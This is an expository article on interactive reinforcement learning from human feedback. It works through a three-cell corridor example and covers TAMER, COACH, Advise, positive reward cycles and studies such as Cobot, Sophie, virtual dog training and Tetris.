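# Learning from Human Feedback and Critiques in Interactive Reinforcement Learning

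## What the agent receives and what it has to decide

In interactive reinforcement learning, a person teaches a computer program by reacting to what it does. The person, called the trainer, watches the program, called the agent, try something and responds with a button press for "good" or "bad", a spoken word, or a remark about what went wrong. The agent adjusts its behaviour, and the process repeats until it behaves as the trainer wants. The trainer does not need to know how to program, or even how to perform the task.

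The idea is about as old as artificial intelligence. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that one might teach a machine as one teaches a child, and to the "Advice Taker" that John McCarthy described in 1959. The best-known related technique today is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to tune language models. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people giving this feedback mostly pick the better of two outputs, which is a small part of what they can express.

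An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns from a reward function, a formula that someone writes in advance to assign a number to each of the agent's actions. Metz and colleagues observe that for many real problems, writing this formula is as hard as solving the problem. A trainer's feedback can replace the formula, but nobody has defined exactly what that feedback means, so the agent's designer has to decide what a "good" from the trainer stands for.

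### A corridor with a house at the end

One small task can show how the main answers differ. Three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row, with a house to the right of C. The agent starts at A and can step left or right. There is a wall to the left of A, so an agent that steps left from A stays at A. The run ends when the agent enters the house. The trainer wants the agent to reach the house in as few steps as possible.

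The *state* is the agent's situation, here the cell it stands in. An *action* is a move it can make. The *policy* is its rule for choosing actions in each state, often with probabilities. For example, an untrained agent might step left or right with probability one half each. The *reward* is a number that follows each action. In the corridor, the true reward is −1 per step, so shorter walks score higher. The agent never sees these rewards, which are used only to evaluate it.

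The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, with later ones possibly counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 every reward counts in full, and the straight walk from A to the house has a return of −3. At γ = 0.5 the same walk has a return of −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −1.75. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The return is then −1 whichever way the agent steps, so an agent that learned from the true reward would value left and right equally. The corridor is undiscounted (γ = 1).

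### What each move is worth

Two functions measure how good a situation is for an agent with a given policy. The *value* V(s) is the return to expect from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in state s first and follows its policy after that. V is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

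A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

It measures how much better an action is than what the agent would get on average from the same state. (With brackets and two arguments, A is the advantage; on its own it is the leftmost cell.)

For the agent that moves at random, the values follow from three equations. Each step costs 1 and leads with equal chance to the cell on either side, and the house is worth 0 because nothing happens there:

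V(A) = −1 + ½V(A) + ½V(B)

V(B) = −1 + ½V(A) + ½V(C)

V(C) = −1 + ½V(B) + ½ · 0

The first equation simplifies to V(A) = V(B) − 2. Substituting that into the second gives V(B) = V(C) − 4, and substituting this into the third gives V(C) = −3 + ½V(C). So V(C) = −6, V(B) = −10 and V(A) = −12. This means a random walker starting from A takes twelve steps on average to reach the end, which is only three steps away.

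Stepping right at C gives a reward of −1 and ends the run, so its action value Q is −1. Stepping left at C also gives a reward of −1 but leads to B, which has a value of −10, so Q is −11. Subtracting V(C) = −6 gives an advantage of +5 for right and −5 for left. The same calculation gives the table's values for the other cells. The last column shows the feedback of a trainer who calculates nothing and gives +1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left.

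| Cell | V | Q, right | Q, left | Advantage, right | Advantage, left | Trainer, right / left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −11 | −13 | +1 | −1 | +1 / −0.5 |
| B | −10 | −7 | −13 | +3 | −3 | +1 / −0.5 |
| C | −6 | −1 | −11 | +5 | −5 | +1 / −0.5 |

The trainer's numbers do not resemble the true reward, which is −1 everywhere. Their signs match both the advantages and a plain list of right and wrong moves in all six cases, but their sizes match the advantages in only one. So the comments alone are not enough to tell which of these quantities, if any, the trainer has in mind. The trainer also gives more praise than blame, a bias that Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, describe as typical of people who train agents.

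### The kinds of comment

The trainer's +1 and −0.5 are *evaluative feedback*, which rates what the agent did but doesn't specify what it should have done instead. Evaluative feedback can be a number on a scale, a plus or minus, a word such as "Good!", or a choice between "correct" and "wrong". Najar and Chetouani list buttons, speech, gestures and recordings of brain activity among the channels for giving it.

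When the agent turns back at C, a trainer could also say "you should have gone right". This is *corrective feedback*, because it names the better action. "Go right now" is guidance, because it concerns the next move, not the last one. Najar and Chetouani use "critique" as a synonym for evaluative feedback, but a narrower sense is more useful to someone building an agent. In this sense, a *critique* identifies which part of the behaviour was good or bad, or explains why, as in "the first two steps were fine, but then you turned away from the door".

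Evaluative feedback is more informative in the corridor than in tasks with more moves, because the agent has only two choices and "bad" for one means "take the other". A robot with five moves learns from a "bad" only that the right move is probably one of the other four, and it has to keep trying them until one earns praise.

The agent also has to decide which step a comment refers to. People need time to react, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in their experiments chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it could make 6 to 24 more decisions before the trainer responded. In the corridor, the agent waits after each step, so every comment refers to the move it just made.

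### Four readings of the same +1

Researchers have built agents on at least four interpretations of a +1. The simplest is to treat it as reward and use a standard learning algorithm. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) instead learns to predict the feedback each action would receive, and takes the action with the best prediction. Advise treats feedback as a fallible label of the action as "right" or "wrong", and uses probability theory to infer the trainer's preferred policy from many such labels. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), introduced by MacGlashan and colleagues, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage and shifts the policy in proportion to it.

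| Reading of the +1 | What the agent does with it | What must be true of the trainer | What the agent ends up doing at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to accumulate | Adds up comments over the whole run and looks for the largest total | The wanted behaviour earns the largest total, and no detour earns more | Turns back from the door |
| Approval to predict (TAMER) | Learns the comment to expect for each action and picks the highest | Each comment already takes later consequences into account, and its meaning stays the same as the agent improves | Enters the house |
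| Evidence about the wanted policy (Advise) | Raises the probability that "right" is the wanted move; the size of the comment is irrelevant | The trainer has a fixed policy in mind and labels moves by it, with occasional mistakes | Enters the house |
| Advantage (COACH) | Makes "right" more likely, by an amount that depends on the size of the comment | The trainer compares the move with what the agent usually does | Enters the house |

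In the top row, the agent at C steps left, away from the house, even though the trainer has punished every left step. Entering the house from C earns +1 and ends the task. If the agent instead steps back to B for −0.5, returns to C for +1 and then enters for another +1, it earns 1.5. Each further detour adds 0.5, so an agent that maximises total reward never enters. The literature calls such a loop a positive reward cycle. The trainer gives the same feedback in all four rows, but the agent enters the house in some rows and turns back in others.

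The top row differs from TAMER mainly in the discount factor. Poole and Lee show that TAMER amounts to reinforcement learning on the trainer's comments with γ = 0. Such an agent compares +1 with −0.5 at C and walks in. With the true reward, γ = 0 was useless because every step carries the same penalty and steps differ only in what follows them. It works with the trainer's comments because the trainer knows where the house is and has already looked ahead. Much of the disagreement between the readings is about whether the number describes one moment, so that the agent must still add up the rest, or is already a judgment of the whole course that the action begins.

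TAMER, Advise and COACH all reach the house in this example because the trainer is so consistent, but they treat the size of a comment differently. Advise treats the −0.5 as a full "wrong", TAMER learns to predict mild disapproval, and COACH makes a smaller update than it did for the +1. The methods also respond differently when a trainer's comments on the same step change as the agent improves, as true advantages do.

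The field has moved away from interpreting human feedback literally as reward. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) considers the recognition that feedback is not an ordinary reward to be the central theoretical contribution of this line of work. The literal interpretation may still be right for some trainers. MacGlashan and colleagues, who argue for interpreting feedback as advantage, grant that treating it as reward had some success in training a prosthetic arm controller and a program that took part in an online chat room.

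All four readings also assume that a comment refers to what the agent has just done, which isn't always true. Najar and Chetouani report from earlier experiments that when people can give only evaluative feedback, they also use it to steer the agent's next move. In the corridor, a trainer might press "good" while the agent is at B to encourage it towards the door. If the agent has just stepped back from C to B, every reading in the table applies the praise to that left step. In those experiments, agents learned markedly better once people had a separate channel for guidance.

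### To wait or to ask

The agent can try to influence which comments it gets, as well as interpret them. In *passive learning*, it acts and takes whatever feedback comes, while in *active learning* it chooses what to ask and when. For example, it might stop at C and ask the trainer, "Left or right here?"

An agent that waits for comments may receive them where they help least. The random walker takes twelve steps on average, six at A, four at B and two at C. A trainer who comments on every step therefore spends half of the comments on A, where the choice matters least (an advantage of +1 or −1), and only a sixth on C, where it matters most. Suppose instead that the trainer has patience for only one cell, and that the agent will always step right there afterwards but still move at random elsewhere. The average walk from A falls from twelve steps to nine if that cell is A, to seven if it is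 C, and to six if it is B. Teaching B helps more than teaching C because the agent passes through B more often, although each choice at C matters more. A passive agent gets its first comment at A, because it starts there.

*Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) measured the same effect in two small test problems, a graph and a tree. It fixed the share of states that could carry a reward label at 20, 40 or 60 per cent and trained a policy for every possible choice of states within that limit. The graph has 16 states, so there are 120 ways to label just two of them. Policies trained on the same number of labels differed greatly in return, depending on which states were labelled. The labels were true rewards rather than a person's comments, so the experiment separates the choice of where to give feedback from the problem of interpreting it.

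Asking for feedback interrupts the trainer and delays the task. It is wasted if no possible answer would change what the agent does next, which is the idea behind the value of information. For example, an agent that already steps right at C every time gains nothing by asking about C again.

The agent's reading of feedback also limits what it can sensibly ask. Under the evidence reading, a yes or no fully answers "is right the correct move here?" An agent that accumulates reward needs numbers it can add across different steps, which is a lot to expect from a trainer who has only a button. Under the advantage reading, the trainer has to know how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers cannot look inside the agent and have to estimate its policy by watching it act. If the agent asks about C before the trainer has seen it act, the trainer may still answer honestly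 but has no basis yet for judging whether the move would be better than usual.

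## Treating feedback as reward to be maximised

The simplest way to learn from a trainer is to take a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and put the trainer's score where the reward would go. Q-learning is a common choice. It keeps a table with one number for each state and action, which estimates the return the agent would collect by taking that action and then acting as well as it can. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives feedback f and lands in state s′. It then corrects one entry of the table:

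Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [f + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in square brackets is the new estimate (the feedback plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally tries another.

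In the corridor, the agent starts with a table of zeros, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. It steps right from B and receives +1, which raises the entry for that move to 0.5. At C it turns back and receives −0.5. The entry for turning back falls only to −0.025, because the move leads to B, where the highest entry is already 0.5. If the agent repeats both moves and receives the same feedback, the entry for stepping right at B rises to 0.75 and the entry for turning back at C rises to +0.075. The agent now values turning back more than it did at the start, even though the trainer has punished that move twice.

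A designer who already has a reward function r for the task can add the feedback f to it, so that the agent maximises r + f instead of f alone. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

### Cobot and the virtual kitchen

In *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues described an agent that learned from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chat and act through typed commands. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game called a "roll call", or staying silent. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker reward or punishment. Cobot learned each user's preferences separately and combined the preferences of whoever was in the room.

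Over five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Most users gave too little feedback for Cobot to learn much from them. One user, who gave 594 of the rewards and punishments, clearly liked roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them for that user with a probability of 0.99. Random choice would give a probability of 0.22, since two of the nine actions were roll calls.

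The average reward nevertheless fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied users stopped commenting. The two most dedicated trainers gave less and less feedback even as Cobot came to match their wishes. Average reward is the usual measure of success in reinforcement learning, but with human trainers it can fall while the agent improves.

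*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) looked more closely at what trainers do. Eighteen people tried to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen with about 10,000 states. Sophie used Q-learning with γ = 0.75. Trainers dragged a bar with the mouse to send any score from −1 to +1, and the program gave −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. All but one of the trainers succeeded.

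On average, 69.8 per cent of a trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers praised more than they punished even in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage the robot. They may also have stopped punishing because it had no visible effect. A Q-learning agent responds to punishment only by changing a number in its table.

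Trainers could also click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 trainers gave them for the bowl or the tray while it was sitting empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with the object to deserve praise, so the researchers took these rewards to mean "use this next". Q-learning, however, credits them to Sophie's last action.

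Sophie's trainers also gave more rewards per action as the session went on, whereas Cobot's feedback decreased over time. Some of Sophie's trainers said in interviews that they had come to see their feedback was helping. Q-learning relies on the average reward for an action in a given state staying the same. In both studies, the reward also depended on the opinion the trainer had formed of the agent.

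### How a punished detour becomes the best move

Sophie's discount factor of 0.75 was low for reinforcement learning, and the corridor shows what a higher one can do. At γ = 1, the agent at C never enters the house, because each round trip to B and back earns −0.5 and then +1. At a lower γ, later praise counts for less. Entering is still worth 1, while looping for ever is worth

−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²)

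This exceeds 1 when γ² + γ > 1.5, which means when γ is above about 0.82.

| Discount factor | Entering the house from C | Looping between C and B for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |

At γ = 1 the value of looping is infinite. Limiting the length of the run doesn't prevent looping, because even a single detour increases the agent's return when γ is above the same threshold of 0.82. With γ = 0.9 and ten steps left, an agent that knows the limit loops for eight steps and then goes in.

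In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues define a *positive reward cycle* as a loop that returns to its starting state, departs from the wanted behaviour at least once, and is worth more to the agent than the wanted behaviour. If the trainer's feedback is fixed and contains such a cycle, an agent that maximises it cannot settle on what the trainer wants. The proof is that the agent converges on the policy with the highest value in every state, and the wanted policy does not have the highest value in the state where the cycle begins.

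A loop can earn net praise without trapping the agent in this way. At γ = 0.75, one round trip from C still earns 0.25, but repeating it forever is worth only 0.57, so the agent goes in.

The trainer can also break the loop. Let p be the size of the punishment for turning back at C and R the praise for entering the house, with the praise for stepping from B to C still at 1. One detour followed by entering is worth −p + γ + γ²R, so the agent goes straight in if

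R > (γ − p) / (1 − γ²)

With p = 0.5, the praise at the door must exceed 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and 24.6 at γ = 0.99. Punishing more is easier. A trainer who gives −1 for a step back and +1 for a step forward avoids the problem in this corridor at any γ below 1. The designer can help by adding a task reward that penalises each step by more than 0.25, which makes every round trip a net loss, even at γ = 1.

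### What people do when they train virtual dogs

Whether any of this matters in practice depends on how people reward and punish. Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in a three-by-three grid of garden tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and should reach a house at the top right by walking up twice and then right twice. The other four tiles are flower beds, which the dog should avoid.

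In the opening experiment, 39 people each watched 24 short clips covering every possible move from every tile. Each clip showed a different dog, so participants weren't following one dog's progress. They responded on a slider from an electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The researchers also asked whether a dog would prefer, for example, two scoldings followed by two praises or nothing at all. They counted a loop as positive only if every step in it earned a reward or the participant's own answers made it a net gain for the dog, so they didn't have to assume how many scoldings offset a treat.

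By this count, 36 of the 39 participants produced at least one positive reward cycle. The longest loop took the dog up twice, right, down twice through the flower beds and left to its starting tile. This loop earned +1.20 on average.

The slider arguably mixed two kinds of feedback, since a shock is a physical punishment and praise is a message, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new people. Half used a purely physical scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and 36 of these 40 produced a cycle. The other half used a purely verbal scale from a harsh scolding to strong praise, and 35 of 40 did.

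The participants in the original experiment fell into two main groups. Fifteen praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Sixteen rewarded permissible places rather than correct actions, praising any step onto the path, even one away from the house, and punishing steps onto the flower beds. Only five of these sixteen had failed to mention the house when asked beforehand to describe the task, so misunderstanding explains little of this behaviour. In an earlier account of the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues identified only one participant whose pattern of feedback suited a reward maximiser.

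A trainer who rewards moves to any permissible place is harder to learn from than the trainer in the corridor. Such a trainer would also give +1 for the step from C back to B, because B is permissible. Looping then earns a higher return than entering at any discount factor above 0. At γ = 0, stepping back and entering are worth the same, unless the trainer praises the last step more.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people start with generous praise and withdraw it once the learner has mastered the task, which would eventually remove the loops. They had 37 people train a single dog over eight "days", with its improvement scripted in advance. The dog performed perfectly on days 6 and 7, then walked the six-step loop on day 8. Praise for correct steps along the path had fallen a little but was still strong, at about 0.65, and the loop earned +0.67 on average. The 2015 account adds that the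 loop still earned net positive feedback from 24 of the 37 participants.

In a longer version, 41 people gave feedback to a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row. Praise for correct steps fell to about 0.43, and the loop's average of +0.19 was no longer distinguishable from zero. Given enough time, people may remove at least the longest loop, although shorter ones could remain. But a real reward maximiser would probably start looping long before it had performed perfectly for a week, so people would not get that time.

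The last set of experiments replaced the script with real learning algorithms. In three studies of 180 people each, every participant trained one of six learners for ten days. Four of the learners maximised the feedback, two by Q-learning and two by planning ahead with a complete map of the garden. The other two treated each comment as a signal and used Bayes' rule to infer which policy the trainer wanted. In two of the studies the learner was a dog, which moved at random a fifth of the time in one study and never in the other. In the third, the learner was a small boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

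By the end, the trainers had taught every kind of learner to keep mostly to the path, but only the signal-reading learners consistently finished the task. The reward maximisers walked towards the house and then turned back to collect more praise, like the agent in the corridor at γ = 0.9.

The trainers did not adapt to the reward maximisers. They praised these agents for steps along the path at least as much as they praised the signal-reading learners, and in one study they praised planners slightly more than Q-learners. In all three studies trainers had less success with planners than with Q-learners, because planners are better at finding the loops.

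The reward maximisers could learn the task. Ho and colleagues also ran simulated teachers that gave a large reward for entering the house along the path and moderate punishments for stepping onto the flower beds or walking backwards. With these incentives, all six learners eventually succeeded. The human feedback failed because people didn't set up such incentives, even when their own approach was visibly not working.

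These results come from one small map and online participants with little at stake. The virtual dogs also had no preferences, whereas a real dog might tire of walking in circles. Still, the same pattern appeared with different scales, learners and cover stories, and most people's feedback was far from what a reward maximiser needs.

### Shorter foresight, or a task that never ends

Given the threshold of 0.82 in the corridor, lowering the discount factor seems an easy remedy. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that designers had already been doing this without explaining why. Agents that learn from hand-written rewards rarely use a discount factor below 0.9, but among agents with human trainers, Knox and Stone found values of 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Sophie and 0 for TAMER.

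To test higher discount factors, they took 19 models of trainers' feedback from an earlier study of the "mountain car" task, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top. They trained agents on each model at a range of discount factors. At γ = 1, the car failed to reach the top within 400 steps, the worst possible result, with all 19 models. At γ = 0.99, it failed with 18 of them. As the discount factor rose, the agents collected more predicted praise and performed the task worse.

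The original trainers had been teaching an agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0, and might have given different feedback to a more far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in which 42 people each trained an agent in a 30-cell maze, with the discount factor set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agent replanned so quickly that it almost always took the best action given the feedback it had received. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and the feedback from 35 of the 42 trainers contained a loop of moves with net praise.

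Some of these trainers evidently tried to adapt. Every trainer gave more praise than punishment when γ was 0, but most gave more punishment than praise when γ was 0.99 or 1. One trainer remarked that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Even so, half of the trainers who mostly punished created a loop. Trainers here adapted more than those Ho and colleagues observed, but their adaptation was seldom sufficient.

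A low discount factor prevents many loops, but the agent then learns only which move to make in each place and nothing about the goal. Knox and Stone kept the discount factor high by making the task *continuing*, so that an agent that reaches the goal returns to the start and keeps accumulating reward. In the corridor, an agent that always steps right would then receive +1 on every step, for a total discounted reward of 1 / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 that total is 10, compared with 2.1 for looping between C and B, so the agent enters the goal.

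Making the task continuing works because the agent can still receive praise after it reaches the goal. If a generous trainer adds the same amount to every reward, the best policy in a continuing task stays the same, whereas in a task that ends, finishing becomes less attractive. The change doesn't help if the trainer praises every step on the path, because the agent can then get as much reward by walking back and forth as by going to the goal.

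Knox and Stone then turned the maze into a continuing task and used 107 new trainers. Agents did about equally well at every discount factor (γ) below 1, but those with higher discount factors had learned more. When the 19 agents that had succeeded at γ = 0.99 were started from each of ten cells off the usual route, 18 found the goal from all ten. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way to the goal, while none of the agents with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

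These results depend on the maze being small. The agent recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which isn't feasible in a large task. An agent that mainly updated cells near its current position, as most practical algorithms do, took 272 steps on average to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the agent that updated every cell. All values started at zero and most feedback was positive, so visited cells had higher values than unvisited ones, and the agent stayed near them. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for the applications of the time and left far-sighted learning in large tasks as an open problem.

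### Where this interpretation works, and how to notice that it doesn't

Treating feedback as reward is safe when the task is a single choice. If the agent picks one of several buttons and the run ends, it cannot repeat a loop of actions to collect more praise, so maximising praise gives the same result as reading it as a signal about the choice. Cobot came close to this case because it made one remark every few minutes and users mostly reacted to that remark.

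The prosthetic arm controller that MacGlashan and colleagues count as a success had a discount factor of 0.99 and, as Knox and Stone point out, acted every 5 milliseconds. One second was therefore 200 steps, and 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, so a reward one second away counted for 13 per cent of an immediate one. An agent with the same discount factor that acted once a second would look further ahead, giving that weight to a reward 200 seconds away. A designer should therefore convert discount factors into seconds before comparing them between systems.

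Treating feedback as reward can also work if someone designs the incentives carefully, with most of the reward at the goal and a punishment for every step back that outweighs the praise for repeating the step forward. Relying on trainers to do this unprompted is risky. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning commonly create positive reward cycles by mistake.

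The designer must also decide how the agent treats silence. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student who writes short, clear sentences because his mentor praises them, and who keeps doing so after the mentor stops reading his work, which a reward maximiser would not do. If the agent in the corridor counts silence as a reward of 0 and keeps learning with α = 0.5, its value for entering the house falls from 1 to 0.03 after five silent runs. The designer can prevent this by updating the table only when the trainer comments, but then the agent learns nothing from a trainer who uses silence to mean "no".

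The clearest sign of failure is that the agent's total feedback rises while its task success falls, as in the mountain car experiments. The designer can see this only by measuring success separately, for example by counting how often the agent reaches the house. Falling feedback proves little by itself, as Cobot showed. Other warning signs are an agent that does every step correctly except the last, a trainer who stops using praise because only punishment has any effect, and performance that gets worse after the designer improves the planning algorithm or raises the discount factor.

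In a small task that ends at a goal, the designer can check for loops before training begins. The designer asks the trainer to rate every move in every state once, computes the policy that maximises those ratings at the intended discount factor, and follows it from the start. If the agent returns to a state, the policy contains a loop. Ho and colleagues ran this check on the ratings from their first experiment, using a discount factor of 0.99, and found a loop for 38 of the 39 participants.

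## Predicting approval and choosing the most approved action

The reward maximiser in the corridor turns back at C because it counts the praise it will collect later. An agent that considers only the comment on its next move goes into the house. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) built an agent of this kind and had people teach it to play Tetris. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), they extended the method to tasks that move too fast for a trainer to judge each action separately.

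### How TAMER learns

Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has a scoring function H(s, a) in mind, which gives a number to every action in every state. The agent keeps an estimate of this function, Ĥ(s, a), and repeats four instructions at each time step:

1. Add up the trainer's key presses since the last step to get a score h. Several presses of the same key count as stronger feedback.
2. If h is not zero, move the prediction for the last action towards it: Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)].
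3. If h is zero, change nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training.
4. Take the action with the highest predicted score in the current state.

The second instruction is the Q-learning update with a discount factor of 0. This makes the problem supervised learning, which means fitting a function to labelled examples, in this case actions labelled with scores. Ĥ can be a table in the corridor, but in a larger task it is a function of features of the state and action, so a comment on one situation also changes the predictions for similar ones.

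After two punishments, the Q-learning agent in the corridor gave turning back at C a value of +0.075. A TAMER agent with the same learning rate (α = 0.5) lowers its prediction for turning back to −0.25 after the first punishment. Its prediction for entering the house is still 0, so it enters the next time it reaches C. Knox and Stone found that punishment made their agents try enough alternatives without random moves. The agent does need some random moves if the trainer doesn't know about a good action, because otherwise it can keep choosing the one that the trainer praises.

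The predictions only have to put the actions available in each state in the right order, even if they don't match the trainer's scores exactly. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) report in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that an agent that predicted a score for each state, instead of each action in a state, learned almost nothing. Such an agent needs the trainer to rank all the states against one another, which is much harder than marking the best action in each.

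A designer with a working agent based on Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, can convert it with a few changes. Knox and Stone advise setting γ to 0, always taking the best-rated action, replacing the reward with h, and skipping the update when h is 0. They also advise removing any mechanism that passes feedback back to earlier actions and trying a learning rate of 0.01 or less.

### Why the agent can ignore the future

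The argument for ignoring future scores is that the trainer considers an action's consequences before pressing the key, so the score already reflects them. For example, a trainer may punish a checkers move that loses no pieces if they expect it to cause trouble later. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent would have to play many games to discover which move caused the loss.

If the trainer judges only what is visible at the moment, neither the trainer nor the agent takes later consequences into account. The mountain car, for example, has to back away from the goal to gain speed. A trainer who punished every move away from the goal would teach the car to push against the hill forever, and the agent has no other information that could correct this. Knox and Stone left open what to do when the trainer cannot see part of the behaviour, or when its results come much later.

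The argument also holds only if trainers comment on past actions, but Sophie's trainers sometimes rewarded actions they wanted next. In the 2009 experiments, the mountain car trainers had instructions not to comment on future actions. Trainers without such instructions will probably make more misplaced comments.

### Comments that arrive late

A Tetris agent that makes one placement every second or two leaves the trainer time to comment on each. In faster tasks, the agent has moved on before the comment arrives. TAMER therefore spreads each comment over recent actions according to a *delay distribution* f, which describes how long trainers take to respond. An action that took place between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ seconds before the comment gets the credit

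cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

This is the probability that the trainer meant that action, assuming that each comment is about exactly one action. The credits add up to 1. The agent compares the score with the credit-weighted sum of its predictions, then corrects each prediction in proportion to its credit:

Ĥᵢ ← Ĥᵢ + α cᵢ [h − (c₁Ĥ₁ + c₂Ĥ₂ + …)]

Suppose the agent in the corridor no longer waits for comments and moves every 0.2 seconds. The trainer responds after 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. The agent walks from A to C, turns back to B and returns to C. The trainer gives −0.5 for the turn when the agent is 0.1 seconds into its next move. All predictions start at 0, and α = 0.5.

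| Move | Seconds before the comment | Credit | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at A | 0.7–0.9 | 1/6 | −0.042 |
| Right at B | 0.5–0.7 | 1/3 | −0.083 |
| Left at C (the turn) | 0.3–0.5 | 1/3 | −0.083 |
| Right at B, second time | 0.1–0.3 | 1/6 | −0.042 |
| Current move at C | 0–0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The agent has stepped right at B twice, so its prediction for that move falls by 0.125 in total, more than its prediction for the turn falls. If the agent had waited for the comment, its prediction for the turn would have fallen by 0.25 and the other predictions would not have changed.

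Such mistakes even out over many comments if the agent varies the order of its moves, but they may not if it keeps repeating the same sequence. Suppose the agent shuttles between B and C and every comment arrives halfway through a move. The agent then splits the credit for each comment equally between stepping right at B and turning back at C, so it cannot tell which the trainer likes. With the usual +1 and −0.5, both predictions stay around +0.25. That is above the 0 for entering the house, so the agent keeps shuttling. Late comments can therefore recreate the loop that TAMER was supposed to prevent. The easiest remedy, where the task allows it, is to slow the agent down during training.

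The designer also has to choose the delay distribution. Knox and Stone used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for the mountain car. Knox, Fasel and Stone proposed a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then tails off, because it resembles the reaction times of people searching for an item on a screen. They also suggested measuring each trainer's reaction time before training.

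The exact length of the time window may matter little when comments are quick. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026), which adds human feedback to learning from demonstrations, compared windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds in one task. Success rates were 69, 71 and 76 per cent, but the variation within each condition was many times larger than these differences.

### Fifteen minutes of Tetris

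Nine people, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science, practised and then trained Tetris agents for about 15 minutes. The instructions gave them some coaching, suggesting that they punish any pattern they disliked and reward a desired move heavily when it finally appeared.

By their third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game score alone:

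| Method | Lines in game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The trained agents started far ahead but finished far behind. Their early lead is a little less clear than it appears in the table, because one version of the relational learner had reached about 42 lines by its third game. The developers rejected that version because it had lost this skill by the fifth game.

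Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not improve further. Knox and Stone suspected that the learning method limited the agent's performance. The agent predicted scores with a simple weighted sum of 22 features, such as the height of each column, and adjusted the weights in small fixed steps. The trainers may therefore have had more to teach, even though the agent's performance peaked at a low level.

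Nineteen people trained the mountain car, which acted about every 150 milliseconds. Each person trained three cars for 20 attempts each, and the first car counted as practice. For comparison, Knox and Stone tuned one Sarsa agent to do well over the first 3 attempts and another over the first 20. On average, the trained cars reached the goal faster than the first Sarsa agent throughout. They beat the second for the first five attempts and then performed about as well as it did.

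Cars taught by the best five trainers outperformed both Sarsa agents, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the second Sarsa agent. Technical knowledge evidently did not explain the difference between trainers, since the four without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Learning from the screen with Deep TAMER

The Tetris agent relied on hand-chosen features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that works from the screen image. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the agent positions a player, releases the ball and can spin it once on its way to the pins.

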